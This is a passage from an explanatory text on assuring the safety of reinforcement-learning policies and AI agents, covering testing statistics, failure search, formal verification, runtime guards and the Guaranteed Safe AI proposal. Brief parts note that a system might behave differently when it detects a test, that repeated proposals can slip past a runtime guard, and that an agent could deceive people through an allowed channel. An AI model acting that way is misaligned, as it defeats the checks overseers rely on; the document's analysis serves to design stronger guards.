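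Testing can support modest reliability claims, but extreme reliability is harder to establish. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels. Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach their standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a walker chooses its torques 125 times a second, so its testing problem is more like a flight controller's.

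Simulation can make this testing faster. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion hours in about four months. However, the result would describe the simulated robot, and to support such a strong claim about the real one, the simulator would have to be accurate enough to reproduce a failure that happens once in a billion hours.

### Miles on the road

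The same problem applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety, using American accident rates for 2013 as the benchmark. The table gives the distances needed for 95% confidence and the time 100 cars would take to cover them, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Event, with its rate among human drivers per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than that, with no failures in the test | To measure the fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | To show a rate 20% lower than the human one |
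|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. Better cars fail less often, so measuring their failures takes longer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries by test-driving alone, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever method they use.

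These figures hold only if the failure rate per mile is constant, and it would not be if the developer kept changing the driving policy. If a company with 100 cars retrains the policy every month and counts only the miles driven since the last change, it has about 1.8 million miles to count each month. If the cars never crash, that is just enough to show that the new policy crashes no more often than people do. It isn't enough to show the same for injuries, and it is less than 1% of the miles needed for deaths. Whether the older miles also count depends on how similar the new policy is to the old one, which the company can't easily tell from the parameters.

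Butler and Finelli looked at whether repairing a program during testing could shorten the process. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on one input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the level required for a flight and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take over 300,000 years. They could extend the trend because each repair had improved the program. Training a policy to fix one fall can bring back others, as the parking agent's 20 new failures suggest, so a developer has less reason to expect steady improvement.

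Another idea is to use run-to-run variation by training three policies with different seeds and letting them vote. If each failed once in a million inputs and the failures were independent, two or more would fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. Engineers have tried this with ordinary programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Policies trained on the same simulator and reward could easily share weaknesses too, as KataGo and the Go program with a vision transformer did.

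Testing can't show whether the failures are independent, either. Suppose each of the three policies fails once per 100,000 hours, and at least two fail together once per 10 million hours. A developer could test for a century without seeing a joint failure, conclude that the policies fail independently, and underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor of hundreds.

### How many training runs?

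A developer who plans to retrain without repeating the full test needs evidence about the training procedure. The same formula applies, with training runs in place of episodes. If five runs out of five are good, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs is still $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. To bring the bound down to 5%, the developer needs 59 good runs and no bad ones. If 30% of runs fail, as with PPO on pendulum-swingup, a team that trains five times has a 17% chance of seeing no failures.

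For a safety claim, the policy from each of those 59 runs also needs its own test, because a walker can earn a high return and still fall too often. Checking that a policy falls in at most one of every 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or three million steps, which is three times as many as a training run of one million. If all 59 policies pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most slightly more than 5% of the policies from this procedure would fall too often. The tests take about 177,000 episodes in total, compared with 3,000 for a claim about a single frozen policy. The claim also puts no limit on how often the policies that fail the standard might fall.

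### Choosing the policy with the highest return

The version of a policy chosen for freezing is usually the one with the highest return. But return is a poor guide to falls. The fast runner scores well despite falling every time, and rare falls barely lower the average. A walker that falls halfway through one episode in fifty loses only about 1% of its average return, so it can easily rank above a slower walker that never falls.

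Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, distinguishes reward faults, in which an agent earns less reward than it should, from functional faults, in which it reaches an unsafe state. A functional fault can increase an agent's reward. For example, a car that ignores a stop sign can earn more because it arrives sooner.

Suppose the developer selects by falls instead and tests 50 saved versions for 600 episodes each. By the rule of three, a version with no falls in 600 episodes has a failure rate below 5 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But if all 50 versions have a true failure rate of 6 in 1,000, each has about a 2.7% chance of finishing its test without a fall, and there is a 75% chance that at least one does. The developer would pick that version and wrongly claim a failure rate below 5 in 1,000, even though the arithmetic is correct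 for a single policy.

Choosing the policy first and then testing it on new episodes avoids the problem. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) builds this into a training method. The method picks a candidate policy from one set of data, then runs it on fresh, independent episodes and accepts it only if the new failure rate is low enough. The true failure rate is then, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, no higher than the observed rate plus

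$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\zeta)}{2M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of new episodes, $m$ the number of safety constraints, and $\zeta$ the accepted chance of error. This margin allows for failures during the test, but it is much wider than the rule of three when there are none. With one constraint, $\zeta = 0.05$ and 3,000 clean episodes, it gives an upper limit of 2.5%, compared with 0.1%.

The developer can also correct for having looked at all 50 versions by requiring 99.9% confidence for each instead of 95%. Each version then needs about 1,380 clean episodes instead of 600 to support the same claim. The number of attempts matters even when each candidate is tested on fresh data. If a developer tests 20 bad policies one after another and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

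Ordinary testing may also fail to distinguish between the candidates. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of an agent controlling a simulated humanoid, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, more than the agent had used for training, 36 of the 50 had not failed once, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them.

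### Searching for failures

Most random tests put the agent in easy situations. To find the hard ones, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tried using records from the agent's training, since early versions of an agent fail often. They trained a network on these records to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. To look for a failure in the finished agent, their method draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

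"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" (Uesato et al., 2018) tested an adversarial search for failures on five agents in each of two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid on its feet. The search found a car failure after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and a humanoid failure after a median of 33, compared with 110,000. The median reduction across agents was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding even one humanoid failure.

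A simpler search replays the starting conditions from which the agent failed during training. On the humanoid, the median search took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but one of the five agents no longer failed from any of those conditions, though it still failed from others. The method with the prediction network also assumes that old and new versions fail in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues point out that it is not enough if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

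Many testing methods look for low returns. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) explains why this stops working with well-trained agents. In the cart-pole task, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful episode earns the same reward, so the returns don't indicate which ones nearly failed. The paper's method favours settings that the tester expects to be hard, such as landing a spacecraft that starts at high speed. It also places each new test far from earlier ones, because an agent may pass a difficult task and fail an easier one. This reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Some of the failures the researchers mapped formed solid blocks of neighbouring settings, and others were isolated points. If failures can be isolated points, a developer can infer little about nearby settings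 from a passed test.

INDAGO trains a network to predict passes and failures from the starting conditions in the training log, then searches for conditions that the network predicts will lead to failure. *FairTest* (2026) reports that INDAGO found 50% more failures than the best earlier method. DreamTest also uses the rest of the log. Xu and colleagues trained a world model, like the one behind the lunar lander, to predict the whole episode from given starting conditions, including the agent's actions, and to estimate whether it ends in failure. DreamTest then searches for conditions that the model rates as likely to fail and runs only the most promising ones in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions found on average 29% more new failures than the best rival methods on the parking task, 22% more on a humanoid and 79% more on a self-driving car.

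Xu and colleagues counted only failures not already in the log, because a search that starts from known failures can score well just by repeating them. One limitation is that the world model learns the agent's behaviour from the log, so it imitates a mixture of earlier versions of the agent. The simulator check removes false alarms but can't reveal failures that the model never generated.

Finding failures helps fix them, but it doesn't show how many remain. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the space of failures. Zolfagharian, who uses evolutionary algorithms to search for functional faults, also writes that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation. A search may therefore find no failures even if the policy is unsafe.

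### From a search to a failure rate

Importance sampling uses such a search to estimate how often a policy fails. The tester picks difficult starting conditions more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\, C_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the starting condition of test $t$, $p$ is its probability in use, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $C_t$ is 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it didn't.

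Suppose one starting pose in 100 is awkward for the walker, and the walker falls from a tenth of the awkward poses and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 1,000, so 3,000 random episodes would contain about three falls. If the tester makes half of the poses awkward, 3,000 episodes contain about 150 falls. Awkward poses are then 50 times as common as they are in use, so each fall counts for a fiftieth. The estimate is 150/50/3,000, which is again one in 1,000, but it is much more precise because it is based on 150 falls instead of three.

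The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester observes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a failure rate to within 20% takes 96 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that failed 3.6 times per 10,000 episodes. At that rate, ordinary testing would take about 2,800 episodes to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

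In Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. In the car experiment, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose the walker also falls every time it starts from a certain pose, which makes up one start in 1,000 in use but, because the tester overlooked it, only one in 100,000 in the test. The true failure rate is now one in 500. In 97% of tests of 3,000 episodes, the pose never comes up, and the estimate stays at about one in 1,000, half the true rate. In the other 3%, the pose comes up and its fall counts as 100 falls, which pushes the estimate above 3%. The estimates are therefore right on average, even though about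 97% of them are too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and addresses it when estimating the chance that a language model fails on one fixed prompt. The tester samples answers from a different distribution in which failures are more common. If that distribution gives too little probability to some kinds of failure, the estimate can be far too low even though the tester sees more failures than before. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside importance sampling and using the estimate from random testing if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but offers little protection against failures that are too rare for random testing to find.

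### What a probability bound assumes

Every bound that comes from testing, by whatever method, depends on conditions that the test itself can't check.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The policy in use is the one the developer tested | The developer updates it, or a language model moves to a server that rounds differently |
| The developer knows how often each situation arises in use | The floor is more slippery than expected, or an opponent looks for situations that make the policy fail |
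| Each test episode is independent of the others | One run leaves accounts online that later runs find and use |
| The developer chose the policy before collecting the test data | The developer picks the version with the cleanest record |
| The test recognises every failure | An attacker takes over a machine and the agent restores it before the test checks |
| The failure rate stays constant | Motors wear out |

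Prashant and Easwaran (2026) state their assumptions in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, which makes their method a useful example. They want upper and lower bounds on the chance that a policy violates a safety constraint. They run the policy 1,000 times, mark each episode as safe or unsafe, and fit two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one lenient. States between the two boundaries are uncertain. A second network generates new examples of these states, and the agent trains further from starting positions likely to lead to them.

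They tested this with PPO on the ant-like robot and on cart-pole, using 100,000 episodes of ordinary training followed by 100,000 episodes of targeted training. The bounds on the chance of a violation narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18% for the ant and from 21–48% to 10–15% for cart-pole. When PPO continued its ordinary training instead, the bounds ended at 20–45% for the ant and 21–43% for cart-pole. The targeted training helped, and the policies also earned high rewards. But a policy with up to an 18% chance of breaking a safety rule is far less reliable than a car or an aircraft needs to be.

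The bounds assume that every starting position is safe and that the sampled test episodes are representative of those in use. Prashant and Easwaran call the second assumption trivial, which is true for a robot that stays in its simulator, but it would be the hardest assumption to defend for a robot used outside it. They also had to recalculate the bounds after the second phase of training, because it had changed the agent they tested.

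## Guarantees from proof and from runtime guards

Unlike a test, a proof covers every situation in a stated set, including those nobody has tried.

Engineers can check a trained network's single decisions with a program called a verifier. They give it the network, a range of inputs and an output that must never occur. The verifier finds an input in the range that produces the forbidden output, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

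### A network with one hidden unit

Suppose a small network balances a pole. Its only input is the pole's tilt $x$ in radians, and its output is a torque $u$:

$$h = \max(0,\ 4x - 0.2), \qquad u = 0.5 - 2h$$

The hidden unit $h$ passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The developer needs to know that the network always pushes back when the pole leans by 0.2 to 0.3 radians. Over that range, $4x - 0.2$ runs from 0.6 to 1.0, so $h$ does too, and the torque runs from −0.7 to −1.5. The network therefore pushes back with a torque of at least 0.7 at every tilt in the range. Testing could not check every tilt because there are infinitely many.

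For tilts from −0.1 to 0.3, the unit is off in one part of the range and on in the rest, so the verifier has to consider both cases. A network with 32 such units can have up to $2^{32}$ on/off combinations, about 4.3 billion, and one with 128 units can have more than $10^{38}$. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by bounding the input to each unit, which often shows that the unit stays on or stays off throughout the range.

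### Following the system over time

A harmless-looking torque can still lead to a fall several steps later, so a safety proof usually has to cover the whole loop of network and environment. Suppose the pole's tilt changes from one step to the next according to

$$x' = 1.1x + 0.1u$$

Without any torque, the pole leans 10% further at every step. When the network is in control and its hidden unit is on, the next tilt is $x' = 0.3x + 0.09$. Starting tilts between 0.2 and 0.3 shrink to between 0.15 and 0.18 after one step, and to between 0.135 and 0.144 after two.

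A simple verifier gets a much looser bound. It bounds $1.1x$ between 0.22 and 0.33 and $0.1u$ between −0.15 and −0.07, then adds the two ranges to get tilts between 0.07 and 0.26. The next step widens that range to between −0.04 and 0.32. If a tilt above 0.3 counts as a fall, the verifier can't rule one out after two steps, although the pole never comes near falling. The calculation ignores that a large tilt always comes with a strong opposing torque, and every step adds to the error.

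Splitting the starting range in half and treating each half separately narrows the first step's answer to between 0.11 and 0.22. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the range of each of the 17 numbers in the walker's observation just once gives 131,072 pieces.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a cart with four. Both policies were DQN networks with three hidden layers of 64 units. A controller fault carried out each command twice with a probability of 20%. Their program divides the states into boxes and keeps halving them, down to a set precision, until the network chooses the same action everywhere in a box. It then calculates where each box could move, with and without the fault, and an upper bound on the probability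 of failure.

For some of the pendulum's starting positions, the bound was zero, so no sequence of faults could make it fail within the period covered, which was only seven steps, whereas training episodes had lasted up to 1,000. The calculation took about 50 minutes and used up to 225,000 boxes for the pendulum, and took about 30 minutes and used 75,000 boxes for the cart.

In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) calculated the region that a real underwater robot, built to dock in a cage, could reach from each of 500 starting positions, allowing for sensor errors. With their initial verification method, the errors built up so fast that almost every start looked unsafe. Their improved version gave tighter bounds and cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to about 7. From some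 starts, the calculated region still expanded rapidly until it touched the cage, so they had to count those starts as unsafe.

The proofs in this study cover individual starting regions, while the overall reliability figure is a statistical estimate based on how often the robot starts in each one. The method also requires a complete model of the robot and the water, and Dong and colleagues say larger systems remain a challenge.

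Chaotic policies make this kind of proof harder. If small differences double every ten steps, a box 0.001 wide actually grows to about 1 wide after 100 steps, and even a perfect verifier would have to report that width.

One way around the problem is to find a set of states that the system never leaves. In the pole example, every tilt between 0.1 and 0.3 leads to a tilt between 0.12 and 0.18, so a pole that starts in the range stays there forever, and the proof needs to cover only one time step. The same argument can work for a chaotic walker if its motion stays within a set that contains no falls. A barrier certificate is a proof of this type that uses a boundary the system cannot cross. Prashant and Easwaran had no equations for the environment, so they fitted their boundaries to sampled episodes and obtained probabilities instead of proofs.

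*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a 2021 paper on proofs without a time limit, *Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity*, by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker. The difficult part of such proofs is finding a suitable set, which becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

### 780 policies, of which two passed

A developer can also use a verifier to choose among many trained policies. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) does this for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its network has two hidden layers of 16 units. It receives seven distance readings from laser sensors and the direction and distance of the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right.

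The researchers trained policies with PPO, REINFORCE and a version of double DQN, using 52 seeds per algorithm and saving five policies from each seed after different amounts of training. All 780 policies had succeeded in at least 96% of their training attempts. They then checked each policy for six properties. Three ruled out driving into an obstacle when the robot could have turned away, and three ruled out turning on the spot forever.

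| | Double DQN | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies checked | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Passed all three collision checks | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Passed all six checks | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The success rates gave no reason to prefer one policy over another, but the proofs revealed differences between algorithms and between runs of the same algorithm. For example, 64 of the PPO policies never drove into an obstacle slightly to their left, while 196 did so for at least one combination of sensor readings. The verifier considered every possible combination, including some the robot might rarely meet, so a failed check doesn't show how often the failure would happen, and a policy could fail a check and still succeed in 96% of attempts. But when the researchers ran some of the failing cases on a physical robot, it did collide or get stuck.

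Policies also lost safe behaviour during training. In 21 cases, a double DQN policy that avoided endless full turns was followed by one from the same seed that did not. This happened 10 times with REINFORCE and once with PPO. Training a little longer can therefore remove a property the developer has already proved.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes test results look too good, but it doesn't weaken a proof. If one policy out of 780 is proven to satisfy a property for every input, the other 779 don't make that result less certain. The difficulty is finding such a policy. With two passes among 780 policies, a developer would train about 390 for each one that passed, although two passes are too few to estimate the rate well. The developer also has to repeat the proofs after every update.

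Checking a single decision took seconds. Checking a full turn, which covers 12 consecutive decisions, usually took hours, and 9.6% of all 4,680 checks reached the 12-hour limit without an answer. Amir and colleagues also tried a faster search that follows the network's gradients towards bad outputs. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision failures that the verifier found, and it cannot prove that a network has no such failures.

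The two policies that passed were not equally useful, because one moved forward only when an obstacle was twice as far away as the other required. Neither proof covers moving obstacles or longer paths that loop.

The Turtlebot's network has 32 hidden units, and its longest proofs cover 12 steps. Bacci and Parker's networks have 192 hidden units, and their proofs cover seven steps. Dong and colleagues calculated bounds for the underwater robot over 50 steps or more. The walker's policy has 128 hidden units, fewer than Bacci and Parker's networks, but its episodes last 1,000 steps and its physics is much more complicated. A language model has billions of parameters, and its input can be almost any text.

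### Guards that check each action

A runtime guard is a separate, simpler component that checks each action before the robot carries it out and can replace it with a safe fallback. It doesn't require a proof about the network. Engineers proposed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, proven one, and switches to the simple one when the system gets too close to danger.

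Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program can construct a shield from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. Suppose a cart on a track that ends in a drop needs two cells to stop from full speed. The program marks the drop as unsafe. It then marks full speed one cell before the drop, because no action can stop the cart in time, and keeps working backwards until it finds no more such states. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state, so it intervenes while the cart can still stop. Some shields replace unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them, and others remove the unsafe options beforehand.

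A control barrier function does a similar job when actions can take any value in a range. It gives each state a number that stays positive as long as the system is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle. The guard limits how much a single action can reduce that number. If the limit is 20% and the robot is 50 centimetres from a wall, the next action can bring it at most 10 centimetres closer. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the guard replaces it with the most similar action that respects the limit.

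Both methods need a model of how the system responds to actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that in large environments, analysing every state in advance takes a lot of time and storage. One alternative analyses only the next few steps while the system runs, but it has no upper limit on how long a decision might take. That can be acceptable for an agent that can pause, but the walker needs a new torque every 0.008 seconds.

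### One decision by a guard

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, give enough detail about a guard to follow it through a single decision. Their policy balances a pendulum and chooses both a torque $u$, of up to 2 newton-metres in either direction, and the time $\tau$ for which the motor holds it, from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds. Holding a torque for longer means fewer commands, but the pendulum moves without correction in the meantime. The guard predicts the tilt at the end of that time:

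$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + \tau\,\dot{\theta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\,(15\,\theta + 3u)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current tilt and $\dot{\theta}$ is its rate of change. If the predicted tilt is more than 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) either way, the guard replaces the policy's action with the torque $-10.92\,\theta - 2.88\,\dot{\theta}$ for 0.05 seconds.

Suppose the pendulum is tilted by 0.10 radians and is tipping further at 0.2 radians per second. The policy proposes a torque of −0.4 for 0.3 seconds. The predicted tilt is 0.174, so the guard rejects the proposal and applies a torque of −1.67 instead. After 0.05 seconds the tilt is about 0.106 and the pendulum has almost stopped tipping, and the policy makes its next proposal. If it had proposed the same torque for only 0.15 seconds, the predicted tilt would have been 0.133 and the guard would have allowed it.

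Haroon and colleagues prove that each use of the fallback keeps an energy-like measure of the pendulum's motion from rising, but their proof does not cover the policy. The result holds for a simplified model that is accurate at small tilts, and only if the motor can supply the required torque. At a tilt of 0.15 radians, the fallback needs more torque than the motor can supply if the pendulum is tipping faster than about 0.13 radians per second.

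They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't directly show that the tilt stays below the limit, because the tilt can rise briefly while the energy-like measure falls. Yet they report zero violations "by construction", which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. Their test evidence is good, since every episode finished safely even when they changed the pendulum's mass by 30% or pushed it.

The proof fails for the largest system Haroon and colleagues tried, a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables. The fallback is itself unstable at the chosen control interval, and some errors in the simplified model grow by 19% per step, or almost sixfold in ten steps. This caused no trouble in their tests because the trained policy never triggered the guard, but if a retrained policy did, the guard could make things worse. They chose this case deliberately to see how the method would perform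 without the proof, and they suggest restoring the proof with shorter control intervals or a redesigned fallback.

### When the policy can change freely

A guard is appealing because the safety argument depends on the guard and the fallback, so the developer can retrain the policy without redoing that argument. After a bad seed or a collapse during training, the robot would perform poorly but stay safe. In one of Haroon and colleagues' experiments, the policy always held its torque for 0.4 seconds, and the guard switched to the fallback on 80.6% of steps.

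Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when this promise holds. They found that a common way of building guards breaks it. Suppose a guard tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. If the policy can try again after a rejection, it gets several chances to benefit from an error. When every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the guard accepts one is

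$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

after $k$ proposals. That is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The policy doesn't have to be trying to defeat the guard, because planners often generate many candidates and use the first one that passes.

Wan and colleagues' solution is for the guard to calculate the whole set of permitted actions in advance. The error that matters is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action, and this doesn't depend on how many actions the policy proposes or how it chooses them. They prove that controlling this chance is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe actions that holds for every possible policy. Three further conditions turn it into a safety guarantee: the policy has no way to act except through the guard, its own claims can't make the guard less strict, and someone has proved the fallback safe in advance. The probability of a safety violation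 is then at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

where $\Gamma$ is the chance that the guard's estimate of the system's state is ever wrong, $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of an error in the check at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the proof about the fallback. An error chance of one in 100,000 per step adds 1% over 1,000 steps. A check that always follows the same exact calculation adds nothing, so Wan and colleagues recommend confining the statistics to the estimate of the state.

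That estimate can also make a guard depend on the policy. If engineers calibrate the estimate with data from one policy's episodes, retraining can lead the robot into states where the calibration no longer holds. It is also a mistake to combine separate 95% ranges for each measured quantity, because with 13 independent quantities, all the ranges are correct together only 51% of the time.

Partial observation sets a limit that better engineering of the guard can't remove. Suppose a fast stride is safe on a dry floor and dangerous on an icy one. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the guard permits the stride on ice, $\beta$ the chance that it blocks the stride on a dry floor, and $\delta$ a measure of how different the two floors look to the sensors, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Wan and colleagues prove that

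$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

If icy and dry floors look identical and the guard may permit the stride on ice at most 1% of the time, it must block the stride on dry floors at least 99% of the time. With $\delta = 0.3$, the guard must still block the stride on dry floors at least 69% of the time. The developer can keep the robot away from ice, allow only strides that are safe on both floors, or use the fallback whenever the floor type is uncertain.

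Wan and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments, and they assume a single guard between the policy and the motors. They leave open how to calculate which actions are safe and how to prove that the fallback is safe, which are the hardest parts for a complex robot. The walker, for example, can't simply stop in mid-stride as a fallback.

### Training with a limit on harm

Constrained training tries to make the policy itself safer. The developer sets a separate cost for unsafe events, and the algorithm maximises the return while keeping the average cost below a limit. A common method subtracts the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

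$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(g - d)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the measured rate of violations, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ is now the step size for the weight. The weight rises when the violation rate is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The penalty weight can oscillate because the policy takes time to respond to it. Suppose the violation rate is 10% with no penalty and falls by 5 percentage points for each unit of the previous round's weight. The limit is 5% and the step size is 20. Starting from zero, the weight repeats the cycle 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0, while the violation rate goes 10%, 10%, 5%, 0%, 0%, 5%. The weight is already too high when the violation rate first reaches the limit, so the rate keeps falling, and the same delay lets it rise past the limit later. The rate averages exactly 5%, so the constraint holds over the whole run, but a developer might save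 a policy with a rate of 0% or 10%. A step size of 5 removes the oscillation in this example but slows the response to violations.

Haroon and colleagues compared this method with their guard, using three seeds. On the pendulum, the final policies trained with a penalty weight exceeded the tilt limit on 43% of steps on average, with a standard deviation of 49 points. With only three runs, a spread that large means one run was over the limit more than 95% of the time and another less than 16%. The best versions saved during training averaged 8%, but on a simpler simulated quadrotor even those were over the limit 35% of the time. So constrained training can reduce average harm and still leave large differences between runs.

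A limit on average cost allows individual dangerous actions even when it works as intended. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns the overall limit into a runtime guard. At each step, the guard divides the remaining cost allowance by the number of remaining steps. If an episode of 100 steps has an allowance of 10, each action may initially have a cost of up to 0.1. If the policy has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit drops to 0.04. The guard also becomes stricter in heavy or changing traffic.

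In four driving simulations, this reduced the average collision rate of a DQN policy from 8.2% to 0.7%. The remaining collisions do not contradict the theorem, which covers a cost based on the distance to other vehicles and assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists. A car between two others in heavy traffic may have no such action.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of harm under that model.

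The pendulum guard is a small example with all three parts. Its world model is the equation for the tilt, its specification is the limit of 0.15 radians, and its verifier is the calculation showing that the fallback doesn't add energy.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because tests may not resemble real use and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also allow for weaker guarantees where a full proof is impossible, including estimates that improve with more computing power.

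The most serious objection concerns the world model. Engineers have good equations for pendulums, but Dong and colleagues' docking robot needed a complete model of its surroundings. An agent that sends emails and runs programs on the internet affects people and other software, so its model would have to predict their responses. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. If the model is too cautious, the verifier will reject almost everything useful, just as the simple calculation for the pole predicted a fall that could not happen.

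Writing the specification is also difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causing harm" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or a probability distribution over them. Even a narrow behaviour such as admitting failure can be hard to specify. For example, a specification based on Feng and colleagues' search for set phrases would sometimes misjudge whether a model had been honest.

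Stopping is more often a safe fallback for language-model agents than for walking robots. But stopping doesn't undo a message the agent has already sent, and stopping halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another can leave both unusable.

Guards can enforce narrow rules for such agents without a model of the whole world. A guard could block every network connection except those on an approved list, and the rule would hold however the model had been trained, as long as the agent had no other way to connect. But the guard couldn't stop the agent from deceiving someone through an approved email service. Guards are also limited by what they can observe. The same command might delete an old copy of a folder or the only copy, and a guard that checks only the command has to treat both cases alike.

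## Guarantees from a controlled development process

Nobody can test a flight computer for three billion hours, so aviation authorities also examine the process used to develop its software. The main standard for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issues the same text as ED-12C.

### How aircraft software earns trust

Under DO-178C, engineers first grade software by the worst effect its failure could have, from Level A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A Level D program has to meet 26 objectives, while a Level A program has to meet 71, and someone other than the author has to check 30 of those.

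Suppose a lift company adopted these rules for its door interlock. Its engineers would first write the requirement that the motor may run only while both door contacts read "closed" and nobody has pressed the emergency stop. They would then write more detailed requirements, such as how often the program reads the contacts, and finally the code. Their records would link every requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check it. They would also have to trace every line back to a requirement, and delete or justify in writing any line that serves none.

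A second engineer reviews the requirements, the design and the code. The team then runs tests based on the requirements and measures how much of the code those tests exercised (structural coverage). At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The interlock's decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough. The motor may run in one of them, and each of the other three changes a single condition and stops it. If a programmer had left in a maintenance switch that overrides the contacts, the coverage measurement would expose it, because it would not be in the requirements and so no test would operate it.

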